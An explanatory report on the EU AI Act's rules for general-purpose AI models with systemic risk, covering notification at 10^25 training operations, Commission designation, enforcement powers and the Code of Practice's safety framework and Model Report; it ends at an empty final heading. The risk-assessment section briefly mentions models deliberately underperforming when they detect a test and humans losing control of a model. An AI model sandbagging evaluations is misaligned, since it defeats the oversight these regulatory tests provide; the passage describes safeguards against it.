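# The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

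## What the AI Act requires of the largest models, and how notification differs from approval

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, and puts the heaviest duties on the companies that make the most capable ones. Those companies must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, of these models and manage the risks they pose. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, impose fines and, in the extreme case, require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

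EU law commonly regulates products through either notification or approval. Under a notification regime, a company must inform the authority but may proceed without its consent. Under an approval regime, the company may not sell the product until the authority, or a body the authority recognises, has consented. For example, a company may sell a new face cream after entering it in a Commission database, but must wait for a marketing authorisation before selling a new medicine. Whether the rules for AI models are closer to notification or approval depends on what a company has to send, when it has to send it, and what the Commission can do before the model reaches customers.

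The timing matters more for AI models than for face cream because some companies publish a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Users can then more easily bypass or remove its safeguards, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025.

### Models, providers and the EU market

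The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A chatbot with its web page, user accounts and filters is a system, and the model is the component that produces the replies. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose AI models gives a rule of thumb for deciding whether a model is general enough to count as one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt. That is roughly the amount of computation used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general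 enough. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its own enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based, though a provider from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it. A company that adapts somebody else's model does not usually become a provider, because the Commission's guidelines count it as one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

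The AI Act classes some general-purpose AI models as having systemic risk. Article 3(65), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces online, ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products built on the model. The Commission's questions and answers give as examples a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and unintended problems in controlling a model that acts autonomously.

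"Most advanced" is a relative term, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. To make the category workable, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. In early 2025, the Commission thought only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

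Most of the duties depend on a model being placed on the market. The amended Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as first making the model available on the EU market. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. This includes offering it through a free chatbot, a download, a cloud service, or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

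It is harder to say whether a model counts as placed on the market when a company runs it only for its own staff. Recital 97 (recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law) treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission interprets this exception as not applying to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, suggests in its overview of enforcement that a model sold only outside the EU might also count if another company builds it into a product that then reaches the EU, though it adds that this has not yet been confirmed in practice.

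Another question is whether the Act applies before a model is released. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act's scope until the model is on the market. But a provider's duty to notify can fall due during training, and Article 55 expressly refers to risks that stem from a model's development. In early 2025 the Commission said that certain duties do apply during the development of a model intended for the market. It said it expected talks with providers of models with systemic risk to begin early in development, and promised further clarification.

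### What providers must do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
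- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content that went into training;
- cooperate with the Commission and national authorities as necessary.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave);
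- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- track and document serious incidents, meaning events that cause grave harm such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duties differ in what providers must send to officials. Providers can keep the technical documentation required by Article 53 on file until someone asks for it. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without being asked. They must also evaluate their models and mitigate risks, but Article 55 on its own does not require them to submit the results.

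Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, partly because a provider can do little about a model once copies are in circulation. The Commission has said that providers of open-source models with systemic risk may need to assess and reduce the risks before release.

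Both articles use broad terms, such as "adequate" cybersecurity and "state of the art" evaluation, and the Act leaves the detail to other documents. Providers may rely on the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. Once European harmonised standards exist, following them will have a stronger legal effect than following the code, because a provider that does so will be legally presumed to comply with the duties the standards cover. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

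### Who enforces the rules, and since when

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*) and instructs it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, not an independent agency, and any mention of the office in the Act legally means the Commission. AI Office officials read the documents and talk to the companies, but the Commission makes the formal decisions.

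This centralised enforcement deliberately departs from the approach under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that the central model avoids the fragmentation that has slowed the GDPR, whose national authorities have been criticised for thin resources and inconsistent decisions. But it also makes enforcement depend on one office, which Christoph considers badly understaffed for the job.

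Others can prompt the Commission to act but cannot act in its place. A national market surveillance authority, which polices AI products in its own country, may ask the Commission to use its powers when the authority needs this for its own work. A company that builds on a model may file a complaint against the model's provider. The Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or require measures.

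The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission, but most of its provisions started to apply later. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the following year, the Commission had no formal means of enforcing them. It used the time to receive information and hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It also promised that if companies that had signed the Code of Practice did not carry out every commitment at once, the AI Office would assume good faith and would not treat them as having broken the Code.

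The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July, postponed other parts of the Act, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that it left the August date unchanged. The European Commission played down the new powers in a short notice on its help site, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It described the dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and said the AI Office might turn to formal powers where they proved insufficient.

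Article 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives providers of general-purpose AI models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that released a model in July 2025 therefore got two years to prepare, while one that released a similar model a month later had to comply from the first day. Companies replace their leading models quickly, so the grace period mostly helps providers with models that are no longer at the frontier. Wilson Sonsini still advises providers to check when each model was placed on the market and to record their reasoning.

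### From notification to approval

Notification and approval are the ends of a scale, and real regimes often fall somewhere between them. Four tests help to place one.

The first question is whether the company can make its first sale once it has done something itself, such as sending a form, or whether the authority must also have acted. The second is whether the company can go ahead if the authority never replies, because it is busy or has lost interest. This second question is often the most revealing of the four, since an authority with few staff will frequently fail to reply.

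The third test is who has the burden of proof. A company may have to show that its product is safe enough, or the authority may have to show that it is not. When evidence is thin, as it often is for a new technology, whoever has the burden tends to lose. The last test is whether the authority can act before release. The power to withdraw a product from sale is real, but it is of limited use if the harm comes in the first week or if customers keep copies that can't be recalled.

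| Step on the scale | What must happen before the first sale | If the authority is silent | Who bears the burden of proof | Can the authority act before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company publishes information | Nothing changes | The authority | No |
| Notification | The company informs the authority | The company may sell | The authority | Only under some separate power |
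| Notification with a waiting period | The company informs the authority and waits a fixed time | The company may sell when the time is up | The authority | Yes, but it needs a further order, often from a court |
| Notification with a power to object | The company informs the authority and waits for any objection | The company may sell when the time is up | The authority at first, then the company if there is an objection | Yes, by objecting |
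| Approval | The authority, or a body it recognises, consents | The company may not sell | The company | Yes, by withholding consent |

Procedures between simple notification and approval are common outside AI. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the federal competition agencies and then usually wait 30 days. To block the deal permanently, the agencies have to persuade a court. In the EU, a company that wants to sell a traditional food from another part of the world can notify the Commission, and national authorities and the EU's food safety agency then have four months to raise reasoned safety objections. The food goes on the permitted list unless one of them objects, in which case the company has to make a full application and prove its case.

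A small change in wording can move a regime much closer to approval. Until 2016, an American company with a new chemical gave the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days' notice and could start production if the agency did nothing. Congress then required the agency to make a finding on every new chemical before production begins. Companies still submit what the law calls a notice, but they can no longer start production just because the agency has not responded.

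### Three rules to measure against

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), its core requirements are that companies publish their safety practices, be more open about how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report certain incidents. Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Every developer of a frontier model, the law's term for the most powerful models, must also publish a transparency report, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists information that goes directly to the state, including summaries of the risks from a large developer's internal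 use of its models, normally every three months, and notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Californian officials may learn of a model at the same time as the public, because the developer may publish its report on the day of release. The officials have no application to approve or reject, so a lack of response from them has no effect, and the state must show that a developer broke the law. The legislature chose this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

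China's rule is much closer to approval. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Article 17, which contains the duty, does not use the word "licence", but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has treated a completed filing as the condition for opening a chatbot to the general public. Baidu, the search company, showed its Ernie Bot to the press in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after getting clearance. The provider has to produce the test results, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out security requirements for such services. If the regulator does not answer, the service stays closed.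 The Measures are still not a general approval regime for models, because they do not cover a company that uses a model only internally or only for customers abroad.

The last comparison is with the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who checks the demonstration. For most uses on the Act's list, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider checks its own work. For biometric systems, it may do so only if it has fully applied the official standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national authority has designated.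 Regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law.

Where a notified body has to assess the system, this is approval by a recognised body. The provider carries the burden of proof and cannot sell without a positive assessment. Self-assessment has mixed results on the four tests. It resembles approval in that the provider must still establish before the sale that it complies, but no outsider has to agree, and the provider can sell without a reply from the authority. Article 43 allows the Commission to narrow that gap by extending assessment by notified bodies to the other uses on the list.

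None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation also made the AI Office responsible for assessing some high-risk systems before sale, with notified bodies doing the work on the Commission's behalf. This role covers systems that require outside assessment and either run on the provider's own general-purpose AI model or belong to a very large online platform or search engine. For systems that run on the provider's own model, the regulation excludes regulated products, which leaves mainly biometric systems. The assessment concerns the finished system, while the model inside it remains subject to Chapter V.

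## The duty to notify at 10^25 operations

The AI Act requires providers to report their own models because companies train their most advanced models in private, and the Commission cannot supervise a model it does not know about. Article 51 defines which models have systemic risk, Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of them, and Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model as having systemic risk on its own.

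### The presumption and the arithmetic behind it

Determining whether a model matches the most advanced ones takes testing and judgement. The presumption at 10^25 operations is a shortcut. It still depends only on the total computation used to train the model, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

A company can estimate this total from its training plan. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for large language models of the standard design:

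C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the number of operations used in training, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to process it (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

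Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 3.6 times the threshold. The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them for each token, and the formula overestimates their operations unless P is the number of parameters used per token.

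The company can also estimate its training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 16,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of their peak, do 6.4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. This cluster would pass 10^25 operations after about 18 days and finish training the model after about 65.

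Providers may use any method to estimate compute as long as they believe the result to be accurate to within 30%. The margin makes no difference for the 400-billion-parameter model, since even the low end is about 2.5 × 10^25. It matters more for a company that estimates 9 × 10^24, because the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. Providers must write down their assumptions and the uncertainty.

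### What computing counts

The total covers more than the main training run. The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as generating synthetic data (training material written by another model) and fine-tuning. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

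| Computing work | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the company keeps private | Yes, including samples it throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the company merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger "parent" model that the new one learns from (distillation) | No |
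| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research that only teaches the company's staff how to train better | No |

If a company generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the operations used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count a failed experiment if it discards all the results. Operations count equally at any numerical precision, so a company can't reduce its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

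A company that modifies the model in the example becomes a provider itself once it uses a third of the original training compute, which is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or about five trillion further tokens. The reasoning is that the original provider could not have foreseen how so large a change would affect the risks. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold for models with systemic risk at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

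If a company modifies a model with systemic risk using more than a third of the original model's training compute, the Commission treats the company as the provider of the modified model. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the company has to send its own notice. In July 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would reach this threshold, but it expected the number to grow.

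### When notice is due and what it contains

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers usually know this before the model meets the requirement, because they reserve computing power well before a large training run and, under the guidelines, should estimate the total before the run starts.

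If the company in the example settles its plan a month before training, its notice is due about two weeks before the run begins. The company may not wait until day 18, when the cluster passes the threshold.

A company whose estimate falls below 10^25 has to keep tracking its total during and after training. If it plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and decides on day ten to double it, the two-week notification period starts on day ten. Additional training after release can also raise a model's total above 10^25.

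The guidelines ask for two things in particular:

- the estimated computation, to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25;
- a description of how the company arrived at the estimate, including any approximations.

The notice gives the Commission little information about a model's dangers. It need not contain test results, a risk assessment or a release date. Signatories of the Code of Practice give a fuller account of risks and safeguards later, in the Model Report they send around release. The procedure for notifying is also simple. Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of a Commission web page, directs providers to a dedicated AI Office mailbox and mentions practical guidance on how to notify.

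Article 52 contains no waiting period. The company may begin training on the day it sends the notice and release the model without receiving a reply. Its other duties, such as assessing and mitigating risks, still apply, but none depends on the Commission's answer to the notice. In the example, the Commission would know about the model more than two months before training ended and could use that time to talk to the company, but the notice itself would not allow it to stop the training or the release.

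One notice can also cover several releases. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and most general stage of training) as one model. On this reading, a company that releases three successively better versions built on one such run has to notify only once.

The duty also has a gap below the threshold. Legally, a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk however little computation went into it, and its provider has to comply with Article 55. But until the Commission adopts further criteria, the guidelines recognise only two triggers for a notice, the 10^25 threshold and the one-third rule for modified models. The provider of an unusually efficient model could therefore have every duty that comes with systemic risk except the duty to notify the Commission.

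It is also somewhat unclear whether early notice is expected from a company that has not decided whether to sell in Europe. The guidelines call for early notice from companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the EU market. That intention is harder for officials to establish than the amount of computation used.

### Contesting the classification

A provider may argue in its notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but it has to prove this. If the provider disputes the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission assesses whether the arguments are supported well enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

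The provider's most promising argument is that its model is not among the most advanced. It needs benchmark results to support this, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The European Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, size, training data, expected use of tools and anything else that bears on its capabilities. Officials will consider how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, so the argument is more likely to succeed at 1.1 × 10^25 than at 3.6 × 10^25.

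Such a provider benefits as time passes, because the Commission compares its model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A model that would have matched the best in 2023 may now be well behind today's best, even though it still exceeds the threshold.

A provider cannot take its model out of the systemic-risk class by arguing that the model has good safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep managing. The provider can count the safeguards towards its duty to mitigate those risks.

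Before rejecting a provider's arguments against classification, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. It must also give the provider access to the file and state its reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, and the provider must comply with the duties for models with systemic risk in the meantime. Delay therefore hurts a provider that wants to escape the classification, but it does not keep the model off the market.

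If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider of its decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that its information was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk without a notice from the provider. It can do this if the provider failed to give a required notice, or if the presumption does not cover the model but its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may act on its own initiative in both cases, and in the second it may also act after an alert from the Scientific Panel. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to the Future of Life Institute.

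When deciding whether a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The first criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the computation used for training and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The cost, duration or energy consumption of training can be used instead of a direct count of operations. Recital 111 also lists the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Under the annex as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

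The criteria have no set weights or minimum score, so the Commission has considerable discretion. It could designate a model with modest capabilities and an enormous number of users, or a little-used model that is unusually good at acting on its own. The Commission has said that autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

When the duties begin depends on the reason for the designation. A provider whose model the Commission designates under Annex XIII must comply from when it learns of the decision. If a provider failed to notify, its duties date back to when the model first acquired high-impact capabilities. It may also have to pay a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, Article 52 does not prohibit the sale of a model because its provider failed to notify, whereas a medicine cannot be sold without authorisation.

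Designation determines which duties apply to a model but neither permits nor forbids its sale. The Commission did not use it in spring 2026, when it could not obtain Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A provider can ask for a reassessment of an Annex XIII designation after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

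### What is known of notices and designations

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The list would let customers, researchers and national authorities see which models come under the stricter rules. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed official list, and no confirmed public record of which providers have notified, any designations, or any successful challenges to a classification.

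Under the guidelines, providers that were already training or planning such models on 2 August 2025 were to notify within two weeks, by the middle of that month. The European Commission has since confirmed that the AI Office received information from providers during the first year, but without giving the number of notices or naming the companies.

Press reports do not show which companies have notified the Commission. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of models that the new rules would cover, but this is not evidence that any of them had done so.

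The AI Office seems to have a working idea of which providers have models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reported that these providers had received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler adds that the AI Office expected providers to have already checked the criteria for systemic risk. The Office must have had some basis for choosing whom to ask, whether notices, its own estimates or both.

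There is no official count of models above 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025, using its own estimates where developers had not published their figures, and the number must have grown since. A complete public list could still be shorter, because some of those models may not be on the EU market, the Commission may treat several as versions of one model, and providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

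### Whether computation is a good trigger

The main advantage of a threshold based on computation is that a company knows the figure early, because it has to plan and pay for computing power before training begins. The full range of a model's capabilities, according to Recital 111, may become clear only after release. Under a rule based only on test results, the Commission would learn about a model much later.

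Training computation is fairly easy to estimate. It combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which officials can compare with the chips and time a company has used. Small developers don't need to work out whether they are covered, because the European Commission estimated in early 2025 that training a model at this level costs tens of millions of euros.

A company's count of operations depends partly on its own judgement, and outsiders rarely have the figures they would need to check it. A company close to the threshold has to decide which experiments contributed to the model and which only taught its researchers something. It can make those decisions in its own favour without saying anything plainly false.

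A more serious problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a company could match a 10^25-operation model two years later with 2.5 × 10^24 operations and would not have to notify anyone. Better and cheaper chips also bring more companies above the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. A fixed threshold therefore misses some capable models and includes some ordinary ones, and raising or lowering it makes one of these errors worse.

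The Commission can correct misclassifications on either side of the 10^25 threshold, but not equally well. The provider of an ordinary model above the threshold can contest its classification and has strong reason to do so. The Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold only if it learns of the model without a notification, and the provider has little reason to help.

A model often gives better answers if it works longer on each question, tries several solutions or uses other software. This computation at run time does not add to the training total, because the Act counts only computation before deployment. Training a model to reason in this way does count, since it changes the parameters. The Commission has acknowledged that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risks because of the software built around it, and here too its remedy is to designate the model.

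Distillation makes the threshold easier to avoid. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were written by a 400-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Generating the trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^23, because a model needs only about a third as many operations to produce a token as to train on one. The total is 3.5 × 10^24, well under the 10^25 threshold, even though the small model may have learned a good deal from the large one, which is far above the threshold.

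The rule on synthetic data limits this route. If the large model generated all 15 trillion tokens and the company kept them private, the 1.2 × 10^25 operations used to generate them would count, and the small model would need a notice. A company's own distilled models are also arguably later stages of the parent model, because the Commission interprets "a single model" broadly. That argument would not apply to a competitor that distils another company's model. The guidelines do not settle the point, and they expressly exclude the parent model's training from the count.

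The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but defends it as the most suitable basis currently available for deciding which models are general-purpose. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the systemic-risk threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so by delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) objects.

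Progress on updating the compute threshold and the designation criteria has been slow. In February, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported on an internal document in which the Commission gave low priority to new rules on the criteria. A LexisNexis summary of the same news, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and says it was unclear whether the low-priority items would be delayed beyond 2026. The Commission can still designate models under the existing criteria. But the consolidated text of July 2026 kept the 10^25 threshold, and both of the guidelines' triggers for notification depend only on compute.

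A higher threshold would spare companies from having to notify the Commission about models that are no longer among the most capable, but it would also miss more of the models that achieve high capability with less compute, some of which already fall below the current threshold. A benchmark would catch some of these models. However, providers could not give notice until they had a model to test, unless the Commission accepted forecast scores, as it is already willing to do when a provider contests its classification.

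## What a company files before releasing a new model

The Commission learns most about a model's dangers from the safety framework and Model Report that companies submit under the Code of Practice after the Article 52 notice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two of the Code's three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the Article 55 duties for models with systemic risk.

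The company with the 400-billion-parameter model can serve as an example again. Suppose that it has signed the Code, settles its training plan on 1 February 2027 and wants to release the model on 1 July. Ignoring public holidays, its timetable looks like this:

| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Notifies the Commission of the model (last day) |
| 1 March | Starts training |
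| 15 March | Confirms its safety framework (last day) |
| 22 March | Gives the AI Office access to the framework (last day) |
| 5 May | Finishes training and starts its final tests |
| 1 July | Releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report |
| 22 July | Sends the full Model Report, if it used the permitted delay (last day) |
| 1 January 2028 | Sends an updated Model Report, if the model has changed and is still among its most capable (last day) |

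### The safety framework

The framework is a company-wide document that describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. It must set out the company's criteria for acceptable risk and the safeguards it would add as its models become more dangerous. It must also give an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. A company that already has a framework can update it instead of writing a new one.

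Under Measure 1.1, the company must confirm the framework, which means approving it internally, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and "no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market". Under Measure 1.4, it must then give the AI Office unredacted access "within five business days". In the example, the Office receives the framework about 14 weeks before the release. If a company learns only shortly before release that its model will pass the threshold, the Office may receive the framework just one week before the release.

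Officials can use this time to question the company's methods, but they cannot yet judge the new model, because the framework contains general rules and need not include the model's test results.

### How the company decides that the risk is acceptable

During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time the computation used so far doubles. Before release, it must complete a full risk assessment. Every signatory has to consider four risks:

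- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- humans losing control of the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights or critical infrastructure. For each risk, it describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

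A careless test may miss some of a model's abilities. If the company is worried about skilled criminals, its testers must be at least as good as those criminals at drawing out what the model can do. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately does badly because it has detected the test. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

The company then compares the results with risk tiers it has defined itself. For cyberattacks, the first tier might cover models that help a beginner write simple malware, the second might cover models that can break into a poorly defended network unaided, and the third might cover models that can break into a well-defended one. If the new model reaches the second tier, the framework might allow its release provided the company monitors requests and blocks those that look like attacks. The company would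 then have to test how easily users can get around the block, and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the model becomes more capable after release.

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, or take other steps to make the risks acceptable, and then repeat the assessment. The chapter leaves companies to set the acceptable level of risk themselves, and they must then keep the risk below it, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains.

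The company has to justify its criteria, so the AI Office can challenge weak ones, but the Office has no part in the decision to release. The company must state in its framework whether input from governments influences that decision and, if so, by what process. It could apparently satisfy this requirement by writing that it has no such process.

### Outside evaluators

The company must normally also have independent outside evaluators test the model. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, called this requirement controversial. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. They need adequate time and adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards.

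A company may skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must not know of any other difference that would make the new model more dangerous. The earlier model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. This exception suits a company releasing a smaller, cheaper version of its best model. It should rarely apply to a model more capable than any the company has released before.

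The company may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and could not find qualified ones. The chapter's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The example company has eight weeks between the end of training and the release, and a call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing would take up all of that time, so it would do better to start looking while the model is still training.

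Outside evaluators cannot veto a release. The company includes their reports in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains whether and how their findings influenced its decision.

### The Model Report

The Model Report shows how the company applied its framework to a particular model. It must include:

- how the company trained the model and expects people to use it;
- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
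- all test results that matter for understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months;
- any wider change in the risks, such as a new training technique that makes it easier to build advanced models.

The samples let officials check the company's interpretation of its own tests. For example, a model may score badly on a hacking test because it cannot do the task or because it refused to try. If it refused, the low score is little evidence of what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five are too few.

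Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the report to the AI Office "by the time they place a model on the market", so the company can send it on the day of release. The company may not redact anything unless national security law requires it.

The company may also postpone the full report "by up to 15 business days" if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. If it does, it must send an interim report without delay that gives the justification for the release and any wider changes in the risks. In the example, officials might not receive the full test results until 22 July, three weeks after customers start using the model.

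Providers now file both documents and their Article 52 notices through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission. A signatory has to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out commercially sensitive information.

### Updates after release

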